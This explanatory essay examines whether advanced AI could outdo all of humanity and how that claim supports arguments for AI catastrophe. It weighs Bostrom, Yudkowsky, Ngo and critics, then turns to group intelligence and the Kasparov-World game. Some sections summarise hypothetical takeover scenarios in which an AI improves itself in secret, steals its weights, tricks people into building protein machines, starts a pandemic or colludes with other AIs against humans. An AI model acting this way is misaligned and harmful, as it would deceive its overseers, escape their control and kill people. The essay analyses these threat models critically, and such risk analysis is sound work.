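# Could advanced AI achieve what no group of humans could? The claim and its place in the argument for AI catastrophe

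## What the claim says, and the weaker claims near it

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity include a claim about how capable AI will become. This claim has stronger and weaker versions, and people shift between them. An AI system might do a bridge engineer's job about as well as the engineer does, reading the survey data, sizing the beams, checking the design against the building code and answering the contractor's questions. Another might design a fusion power plant, build it and connect it to the electricity grid in one year, when all the world's engineers, working on nothing else, would have needed twenty. A firm could hire someone to design the bridge, but no amount of money would hire people who could deliver the fusion plant in a year.

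The *weak claim* is that AI could match skilled humans at most intellectual work. The *strong claim* is that advanced AI could bring about outcomes that no group of humans could, whether a company, a state or an alliance of states. Even AI that only matched skilled humans would upend a great many careers. But a person can accept the weak claim and still doubt the strong one, which needs further argument.

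### From one professional to all of humanity

Several claims of intermediate strength lie between these two, and they differ in whom the AI has to beat.

The weakest claim compares AI with a typical professional. Müller and Bostrom (2016) used this kind of standard in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of AI researchers from 2012 and 2013. Their standard was a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a team mainly at Google DeepMind, use about the same standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *From AGI to ASI*, defining it by the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will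 be superhuman at many things, since current models already are.

A stronger claim is that AI could outperform the best individual human. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains, and the later survey asked about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". Respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of reaching this level within two years of machines reaching the level of a typical professional, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Both sources compare AI with one person at a time, so an AI could meet their standard by being better at biology than any living biologist, yet still achieve less than the field as a whole.

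A comparison between AI and teams has to specify how large the team is and how long it has. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes a scheme that specifies both, starting with time. It defines a *t-AGI* as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at exams, medical diagnosis and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

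A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together on tasks for time *t*. So a (1 month, 10)-AGI would outdo any ten people given a month, including the ten best people for the job. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo the whole human population cooperating for a year.

An AI system could be at different levels of this ladder for different tasks, surpassing any individual on short ones while only matching professionals on long ones. Ngo expects that by the time a system can match experts who have a hundred hours for a task, it will be far better than any human at tasks that take one hour.

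Ngo sets the limit at a year because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always break up into parts that a person can do without holding the whole in mind. A reader of Ngo's post objected that some things take people longer than a year, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch. The objection matters more for teams than for individuals, because extra people cannot make up for missing years if a job must be done step by step.

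The meaning of "beats humanity" depends on how many people the AI is compared with and how long they work. For Genewein and colleagues, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years supply 300,000 person-years of labour. Eight billion people working for one year supply 8 billion, more than 25,000 times as much. Yet if each step of the problem has to wait for the last, the thirty thousand experts with a decade could well be harder to beat.

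Popular statements of the danger tend not to specify one level of ability. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a superintelligence that is "smarter than humanity collectively". According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they also describe it as exceeding "every human at almost every mental task". These are different levels. A machine could surpass every individual human and still fall well short of humanity collectively, if people working together can do much more than the best of them working alone.

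### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The ladder measures how far an AI gets. A separate matter is what makes it better. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which did much to set the vocabulary of this debate, uses the title word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and it distinguishes three kinds. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises them:

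- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. People can improve it by adding more of them or by organising them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The comparison here is with the gap between humans and other animals.

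Human organisations already have some collective intelligence, though Bostrom keeps the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses the corporation to show how collective intelligence differs from speed and quality. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the design is largely a *parallel task*, which splits into human-sized pieces that many people can work on at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, because much of that work is a *serial task*, whose steps have to come one after another, so finishing it that quickly would take speed. Einstein's invention of general relativity is an example of quality, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed at it.

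An AI that is only a very large crowd of human-level workers has the same kind of strengths as a human group, so it can win only by being bigger or better organised. An AI that thinks faster or better has an advantage that no organisation can recruit. Bostrom holds that this difference may not last, because each of the three kinds could eventually bring about the other two. They differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach".

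### What "could not" can mean

"No group of humans could do it" can be read in at least four ways, and evidence for one reading is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may mean only that no group of humans *has* done what an AI does. Among recent AI feats, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, allow the flow to break down after a finite time. One can test this reading by checking whether anyone had such a proof before. This reading is also the easiest to satisfy, since human mathematicians might have found the proof in another ten years, or in two if more of them had tried. Even machines with one narrow skill can meet it. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, beat the best human players but posed no risk of taking over.

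A stricter reading is that no group could do it *in the time available*. People can write an operating system, but not in a minute. A more realistic example from the same list of feats is the translation of Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In principle, one could test this fairly by giving a human team the same code and the same two weeks. The largest groups can't be tested this way, because no one is going to pay thirty thousand experts to work on one problem for ten years to compare them with an AI. Any verdict about a group of that size will therefore be an estimate.

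The phrase can also mean that no group could do it *against opposition*. For example, no law of nature prevents a human group from controlling every government on Earth, and a fairly small committee could do so if everyone else went along. Every would-be world ruler has failed because other people fought back. Whether an AI could succeed therefore depends as much on its opponents as on the AI, and the answer can change even if only the opponents improve. Researchers can test parts of this with war games or staged cyberattacks on defended networks, but they cannot test the whole, because a successful full-scale trial would itself be the catastrophe.

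Finally, it can mean that no group could *ever* do it. An example would be a theory that no human mind could find or follow, however long it had, just as no chimpanzee could work out calculus with any amount of patience. A single human success would refute this claim, but no experiment can establish it, because past failure does not prove impossibility. Taken literally, the claim is also hard to defend, because people with pencils and unlimited time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including the AI's own. They could also build the AI and have it do the job, a route that Genewein and colleagues consider but dismiss as against the spirit of the comparison. To stay interesting, the claim has to limit the humans' time and tools, which turns it back into a claim about what people can do by a deadline.

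The strong claim is usually that advanced AI could achieve what no group of humans could ever achieve, but most of the available evidence concerns things that nobody has done yet or that nobody could do as fast. The argument for catastrophe depends on whether AI could succeed against human opposition.

### Who is on the human side

All of these readings depend on the *comparison group*, the humans we compare the AI with. It matters how many there are, how long they have, what tools they use, and above all whether those tools include AI.

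Ngo's scheme specifies how many people an AI is compared with and how long they have, but not what tools they can use. Eight billion people with capable AI assistants would be much harder to outperform than eight billion people in 2010, though both fit the formula. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology lets humans do more, so the standard of "better than humans" changes over time. Their definition therefore limits its tens of thousands of experts to the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010, which rules out building an ASI first and handing it the problem.

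Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. That bar is higher, possibly much higher, because humans might be able to use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superhuman range. They prefer the 2010 version, partly because "obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, such a system would still need them to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

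Limiting the human experts to 2010 computers is a sensible way to define a term, but a poor guide to whether humanity could defend itself, because real defenders would have newer tools. A machine might outperform thirty thousand experts with old laptops but fail against the same number who each run last year's best AI model. Stating the strong claim without mentioning AI on the human side leaves out what may be the most important part of the comparison, although the value of that help depends on whether people could trust it.

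### Where the claim enters the argument for catastrophe

The *doom argument* is the argument that advanced AI will probably, or could well, cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. The broader term for the outcome is *disempowerment*, which means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. In its simplest form, the argument has four premises.

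1. Someone builds highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. The goals of at least one such system differ from ours.
3. That system acts on its goals, at humanity's expense.
4. Humanity cannot stop it.

Writers divide the argument into premises in different ways. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses just two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It defines "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so the definition already includes part of the contest with humanity. The contest becomes explicit in the paper's list of ways in which people might survive. The science might prove too hard, or governments might ban the research, and then nobody builds the dangerous systems. The systems might have goals that leave humans alone. Or people might reliably detect and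 disable the ones that have harmful goals, in which case the premise that humanity cannot stop them is false.

People who debate AI risk in public often don't treat this last premise as a separate claim. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found the story of misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human ones) eliminating humanity in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. In the study's reconstruction of that story, the final step is that a "sufficiently capable" AI overrides or displaces humanity, which leaves the premise implicit in the word "sufficiently". Kraus writes that intelligence "is not the same as power", and treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as an open question, separate from how hard it is to give AI the right goals.

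The strong claim matters at this step. An AI with the abilities of one good engineer could have goals of its own and act on them, and it might commit a crime or cause expensive damage, but other people would then deal with it. For "humanity cannot stop it" to be true, the AI would have to prevail against everyone who opposed it, with whatever tools they had by then. Defenders of the doom argument disagree about how capable any single system would need to be for that. Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, also describe a route they call "supernumerosity", in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability control large parts of the economy and its weapons.

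## Why the argument for catastrophe turns on beating humanity as a whole

Suppose the first three premises are true, so that an AI system is pursuing a harmful goal at people's expense, but it is only about as capable as the most capable organisation people have ever built. It might do terrible damage. But police and security services would go after it, as would rival companies and foreign governments, which would lose out if it succeeded. It would also depend on people for electricity, spare chips and repairs, and they could stop providing them.

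Companies can do far more than any individual, but governments can still shut them down. Would-be world rulers have had bad goals but never the ability to win. So the first three premises on their own imply a dangerous enemy, but not extinction or a permanent takeover.

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on the fourth premise, that humanity cannot stop the system. In a made-up example, each of the first three premises has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are, so the chance that all three are true is about 73%. If an AI in that position would win nine times out of ten, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 66%. If an AI with the same goals would win one time in twenty, the chance is under 4%.

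To beat humanity as a whole, an AI would only have to overcome the opposition people actually put up, not outdo everything that eight billion people could achieve in perfect cooperation. That opposition could be weak if people noticed the threat late or spent the time quarrelling. Killing people is also easier than ruling them, and a terrorist group with an engineered virus could kill millions without gaining any power. But an AI that relied on people to run its power stations would soon shut down if it killed them. If its goal required it to keep running, it would first have to be able to manage without us. Most routes to extinction therefore also involve defeating humanity in some way, even in arguments that don't assume the AI has superhuman intellect. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, for example, describes the worry as "total civilizational defeat" and allows that AIs of merely human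 level might achieve it if there were enough of them.

### How the main texts supply the premise

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplies the premise with the concept of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition combined. In his account, whether the first very capable AI would have one depends on how far ahead the leading project is and on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the transition takes a week, the leader has a superintelligence to itself for nearly six months. If the transition takes ten years, the leader is only 5% of the way through when the rival starts, and the two go through most of it at the same time.

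Bostrom then lists six *cognitive superpowers*, which are abilities that would let a mind with no army acquire power over people who have one:

- *Intelligence amplification*: improving its own mind.
- *Strategising*: planning towards distant goals and outmanoeuvring intelligent opponents.
- *Social manipulation*: persuading people, whether a guard or a government.
- *Hacking*: breaking into computers to take money, computing power or control of machinery.
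- *Technology research*: inventing weapons, surveillance tools and means of production.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money that buys influence and hardware.

An AI that had only one of these abilities might still fail. A hacker can steal a fortune, for example, but banks can then freeze the money. Bostrom singles out the first ability because a system that can make itself more intelligent could use that ability to acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only once resistance can no longer stop it.

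Bostrom's argument needs the one of the four readings of "no group of humans could" that is about opposition. Speed matters to that reading because the AI's inventions have to arrive before its rivals can copy or counter them. Bostrom does not need to show that people could *never* invent the same things. The most direct objection is therefore that nobody would keep such a lead for long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes this objection in one of the podcast interviews that *Why They Disagree* covers, arguing that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry.

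The same premise makes AI attractive to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect whoever gets superintelligence first could dominate the world, perhaps by locating an enemy's nuclear submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. If the AI escaped its makers' control, it could dominate the world itself. Supporters and opponents of the race may therefore agree about what the AI could do.

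According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and he asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot currently conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison is a good reason not to trust Fearon's countermeasures too much, but a much weaker reason to think they would fail. If we can't judge what a superintelligence could do, we shouldn't be confident that it would defeat them either.

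Yudkowsky puts less weight on a race between projects. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he begins with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He takes this to show that AI will not stop at human ability or learn only at human speed. He then claims that a sufficiently capable mind with even a modest connection to the world could bootstrap itself to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

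His example is a machine that emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or tricks someone into mixing them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines that spread through the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would have at least this option and probably better ones. He adds that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that people say this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts their shapes. The critics were wrong about that limit, but designing a working factory out of proteins without ever testing one is far harder than predicting a protein's shape, and AlphaFold 2 is little evidence of whether anyone could do it.

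In this story nobody fights back, because nobody finds out in time. The story still depends on the reading about opposition, because people would resist if they knew, and the AI has to prepare without giving them the chance. Yudkowsky's argument does not need the reading on which humans could never do what the AI does, and he rejects a similar view. He writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months.

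In *AGI Ruin*, the strong claim also rules out weak AI as an easy defence. A careful company could build an AI that was safe because it was weak, but that would not stop a careless company from building a lethal one soon afterwards. Preventing this would take something as drastic as destroying the world's advanced AI chips. Yudkowsky uses this example to show how much power is needed and does not recommend it. People cannot destroy the chips now because their opponents are about as strong as they are. He concludes that any AI that could do it for them could also kill everyone.

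This leaves out the possibility that the opponents might reach an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the same institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and track AI chips worldwide. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. Still, the plan relies on human institutions, without superhuman help, to prevent anyone from building the dangerous machine.

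In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant chapter "We'd Lose". Their *Resources for Chapter 6* lists its questions, including how AI could beat humanity in a fight and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. Kraus reports that they compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to find strategies that nobody can now anticipate and to think perhaps thousands of times faster than people. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in an unfriendly summary of the book, adds that the AI would have perfect memory and could copy itself and modify its own design.

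The cavalry officers of 1825 were presumably no stupider than today's officers. They would lose to a modern army because it has two hundred more years of weapons development behind it. A mind running ten thousand times faster than ours could do two hundred years of thinking in about a week, so the comparison makes sense if only thinking takes time. The book's argument therefore needs two of the readings together. The AI must do what people could not do in the time available, and then use the results despite their opposition.

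Some writers make a stronger claim. *Deadly by Default*, a primer by a MIRI employee, says that a superintelligence would do hundreds or thousands of years of human work in an afternoon, and that we could no more follow its plans than a dog can follow veterinary medicine. The comparison with dogs suggests that humans could *never* do what the AI does, which is the reading with the least evidence. The argument for catastrophe doesn't need this claim, because if a plan succeeds before anyone can stop it, the outcome is the same whether or not the victims would have understood it after ten years of study.

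### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who doubt the fourth premise often ask exactly how the AI would win. A specific answer tends to suggest a countermeasure. The 2025 book tells a long story about an AI called Sable, which steals its own *weights* (the numbers that determine how it behaves), gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus reads the story as a list of opportunities for defence. Sable might not get out if companies guarded their weights better, and it might not be able to start a pandemic if the laboratories were more secure.

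Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an argument from chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, because anyone who could would have to play at least as well as it does. But they could easily predict that it would beat them. Likewise, they think that the more capable an AI is, the harder its actions in the real world are to foresee, and the more confident we should be that it will achieve its goals.

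This can sound like a trick, since the result of a game follows from its moves. They explain that the rules of chess settle the consequences of every position, but no player can see them all. A stronger player sees more of them, so when one makes a move that looks strange to you, you have probably missed something in the position.

Elo, the standard rating system for chess, can quantify this. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts one and a draw half. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero at about 3500 in chess and a grandmaster at about 2500. With that gap, the grandmaster can expect about one point from every 317 games, so even a spectator who barely knows the rules could predict that AlphaZero would win.

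The chess argument is a good answer to the demand for a plan. Someone who finds a flaw in the Sable story has shown that Sable would need a different plan, and a better strategist is more likely to have one. But the argument cannot show that AI is a better strategist than humanity. It assumes this, and this is the point in dispute. We know how strong Stockfish is because it has played enormous numbers of games under the same rules, but no AI has a record of contests against the whole human race.

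Everyone knows that Stockfish's goal is checkmate. With an AI, we can predict from the analogy only that it will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Whether that is bad for us depends on the earlier premises about those goals.

Chess also gives both sides the same pieces. AlphaZero beats grandmasters from an equal start, but starting without its queen should reduce its rating to about 1500, based on the same estimate's figure of roughly 200 rating points per pawn. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then be the overwhelming favourite. The figure for the queen is an extrapolation, and a program trained specifically to play without one might do much better. Even so, there is a limit to how much missing material skill can make up for. In a conflict with an AI, humans would start with the armies, factories and power stations, and would legally own the computers the AI runs on.

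Defenders can answer that people may hand over some of those pieces before any conflict starts, for instance by letting AI run factories and manage networks. An AI might also find allies. Rendall and colleagues report a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that it could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The odds would depend on how much control people had given away before the conflict.

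A weaker side can sometimes hold out even when it is behind. In chess, a "fortress" is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes an engine that recommended a line leaving one side a couple of pawns ahead, but failed to recognize that the other side had a fortress and the game was a draw. The same engine would easily beat any human in an ordinary game, so an AI need not be perfect to be far too strong for us. But a draw would be enough for humanity, and no one knows whether the real world contains fortresses that hold against a superintelligence, though Fearon's hidden submarines are one candidate.

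In real conflicts, participants also lack some of the relevant information and only partly know the rules. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that uncertainty about the future grows so fast that, beyond some horizon, more computing power does not help. For example, if small errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days. An AI with better foresight than ours might still plan around its ignorance by preparing several plans at once, and it could hide its preparations. But even good poker players lose many hands, and an AI that has to stay hidden may get only one attempt before people realise what it is doing.

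### One failure could be final

In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost on arrival, at a cost of more than a hundred million dollars. Adler's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the lander to explain the book's pessimism. Tests on Earth can only approximate the Martian atmosphere, and tests of weaker AI can only approximate a superintelligence. Engineers can usually learn from a failure and try again, as NASA did when it went on to land other spacecraft. But if a superintelligence with harmful goals defeats everyone, nobody will be able to try again.

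In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to people having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thinks ordinary human science could solve the technical problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries. Retries help even if people learn nothing from them. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, a civilisation that gets one attempt fails 90% of the time, while one that gets 22 attempts fails only about 10% of the time.

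The strong claim removes the other 21 attempts. An AI that people could defeat might still kill many of them, but the survivors could then study what went wrong. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree on this point, according to *Why They Disagree*. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that a company can recover from a security breach, but there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

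Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that the step from "superintelligence would win" to "we get only one try" requires a sudden jump, in which a single AI quickly goes from below human ability to being able to defeat everyone combined. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can learn from each generation of systems before they face the next. She complains that the book she is reviewing mentions the sudden jump in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. She reports that Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast transition, but she disagrees.

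Yudkowsky and Collier are each partly right. Even if AI improves slowly, there may eventually be a first system that could beat humanity, and nobody can safely practise on that system by letting it try. That part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. But the speed of progress affects how useful earlier practice would be. If progress were gradual, the first system able to win would closely resemble a predecessor that people had already studied and could use to help defend themselves. A sudden jump would remove both advantages. Collier's objection therefore doesn't rule out a possible point of no return, but it makes the claim that humanity would almost certainly fail at that point look much harder to defend.

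Kraus similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first ones strong enough to win. He quotes their online reply that an AI whose failures cannot kill you "is operating under a different regime" from one whose failures can. That is true by definition, but it does not show how differently the two would behave, which would determine whether lessons from the weaker AIs still applied.

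### What falls away if the claim is false

If no AI could overcome all human opposition, AI with bad goals would still be a serious danger, but one that people might contain and recover from. Scher and colleagues list AI risks that they think humanity can probably survive, including wars, economic collapse, new biological weapons and permanent police states. They argue for a decades-long halt mainly because of a different risk, that AI could become capable enough to disempower humanity for good. Without that risk, their proposal would be harder to justify over milder ones, and so would the book's proposed ban, which Collier describes, on owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

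Containment would also depend on whether other AI systems helped humans. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast AI models could read everything a more capable system writes and raise the alarm. By the time a superintelligence exists, he adds, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some with reasons to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to make those agents loyal either, so the agents might make a deal with one another and leave humans out. Kraus thinks this underrates what imperfectly loyal agents could do, since they would only need to be reliable enough that they would not all conspire together.

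He also objects that in the Sable story the rest of the world barely reacts. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. The authors doubt that earlier, smaller disasters would put people on their guard, saying that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says it would take another book to assess that claim. If shocks lead to better defences, each earlier disaster makes the fourth premise less likely to be true.

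A reader can also accept the strong claim and reject the book's conclusion. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (IABIED abbreviates the book's title) imagines scanning the brains of a few able and trustworthy people and running billions of copies at a hundred times normal speed. It says these copies could very likely do centuries of research within years and win most contests of wits with the rest of us. But they would have human values, so their power alone would not mean that everyone dies. One sympathetic *Book Review* accepts the claim in the book's title if "probably" is added before "dies". That version is easier to defend because the AI would only have to win more often than not, rather than be almost certain of winning.

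## How far human groups can pool their intelligence

One person fighting a superintelligence alone would presumably lose. Humanity has a better chance if people can pool their abilities, but how much pooling helps depends heavily on the task.

At some tasks, groups can achieve enormously more than individuals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because his society has accumulated other people's discoveries over thousands of years. Grace also points to the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. Having John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, on the project did not cut the work to an afternoon,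 and an AI somewhat cleverer than him presumably would not have done so either.

For other tasks, a group can do little more than its best member. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Grace points out that human society can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to do it would surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. This assumes that two people who can each solve a 9 couldn't solve a 10 together, though sometimes they could, if each had half of the idea. Where the assumption holds, an AI that is better than any human at a task is also better at it than any group of humans.

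### Votes, averages and best ideas

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several ways people gain from working together. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Because doctors specialise, a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can. People can also teach each other things that would take far longer to work out alone, and they catch each other's mistakes.

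The same page surveys some experiments, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than people working alone. Most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In a 1952 experiment with games of twenty questions, groups outperformed individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These were small groups solving short puzzles, so the results are little evidence of what a government could do in ten years.

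A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 implies that a large group voting on a question with two possible answers can be almost certain to choose the right one, even if each member is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority would be right about 57% of the time with three voters, 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001.

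The theorem also implies that adding voters makes a group less accurate on questions that mislead most people. If each of the 101 voters has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and it would be better to ask one of them at random.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose each of the 101 voters copies one of five newspapers, and each paper has about a fifth of the readers and is right 55% of the time. There are then in effect only five voters, and the majority is right about 59% of the time, not 84%. Real people read the same books and make many of the same mistakes, so real crowds are much less accurate than the theorem predicts for independent voters. Averaging people's numerical guesses has the same strength and weakness, which matters for crowds of forecasters.

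Voting also can't produce an answer that nobody has thought of. For problems that need a good idea, a group can collect everyone's suggestions and use the best one, but the benefit of adding more people shrinks quickly. For comparison, if men's heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 100 men will typically be about 193 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. Making the group ten thousand times larger adds only 16 cm. If the quality of ideas varies in a similar way, a huge group's best idea won't be much better than a moderately large group's. Recognizing the best idea is also harder than spotting the tallest man, and may take someone nearly as clever as the person who had it.

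### Jobs that cannot be split

Extra people also help less when part of a job is a serial task. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. It is about processors in a computer, but it applies equally well to workers:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Here *S* is how many times faster the job gets done, *p* is the share of the job that can be split up, and *N* is the number of workers.

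If a job would take one person twenty years and 95% of it can be split, ten workers finish it about 7 times faster than one, a hundred about 17 times faster, and ten thousand about 20 times faster. With ten thousand workers, the nineteen years of divisible work take less than a day. The remaining year of work still takes a year however many people are hired, and only faster workers could shorten it.

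The formula overestimates what large groups can do by leaving out the time they lose to meetings, misunderstandings and waiting for each other. But it also underestimates them, because it treats the share of a job that can be split as fixed. People can often reorganise the work to split more of it, for instance by testing five designs at once instead of one after another. Organisations also mostly use extra staff to take on bigger jobs, not to finish the same job sooner.

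### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. The game is a rare test of whether thousands of people can combine their judgement on a strategic problem, and writers have drawn nearly opposite lessons from it.

Kasparov played White and moved every other day. The World then had eighteen hours to vote by email (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*), and the move with the most votes became its reply. Four young players, Etienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Elisabeth Pähtz and fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, served as coaches, each recommending a move and explaining it. All four were much weaker than Kasparov, and voters were free to ignore them.

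Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months. Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) reports the company's figure of 6,000 to 10,000 voters in a typical turn. Far fewer people did any serious analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves, and that 10 to 20 people on the game's bulletin board became its regular, respected analysts.

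On one turn, 2.4% of votes were for illegal moves, according to *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen's essay on mass collaboration. One of the essay's readers pointed out that foolish votes did little harm because they were scattered over many moves, while sensible votes were concentrated on two or three.

An earlier crowd had lost badly to another champion, Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov's opponents did better largely because Krush organised them. On the tenth move she proposed a queen move that she had studied for more than a week. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". She then worked through the ideas on the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters, and kept a public tree of analysis that showed each promising move, the best replies to it and the flaws people had found, so her helpers no longer had to repeat each other's work. The World played Krush's choice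 on every turn from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes by a tiny margin. On move 36 her choice won by 37.7% to 37.1% over a move that the analysts on the board thought would lose.

The World came close to a draw. After fifty moves each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn for Kasparov and two for the World. Computers have since worked out every position with so few pieces, and this one is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. On moves 51 and 52 the voters rejected Krush's advice and chose moves that made the defence harder but did not yet lose. On move 54 they followed her advice to give up a pawn, which lost the game. The other three coaches had recommended moves that would have kept the draw.

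Much of the anger at the time was about move 58, when an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation and the World chose a move that players on the bulletin board already knew would lose quickly. On the next turn disgruntled players voted to give away their queen, and Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move. Its position had been theoretically lost since move 54, but even a perfect opponent could have needed 83 more moves from there to force checkmate. Marko and Haworth note that Kasparov's own analysis just after the game missed the winning route. The World may therefore well have drawn without the email failure, even though its position was already lost.

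Nielsen thinks the World became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. A chess player who commented on the essay instead gave most of the credit to Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman. The commenter thought two grandmasters below Kasparov's level, analysing together, would be about his equal at one move per day, because a champion's ability to calculate at the board matters less when everyone can look things up and move the pieces around.

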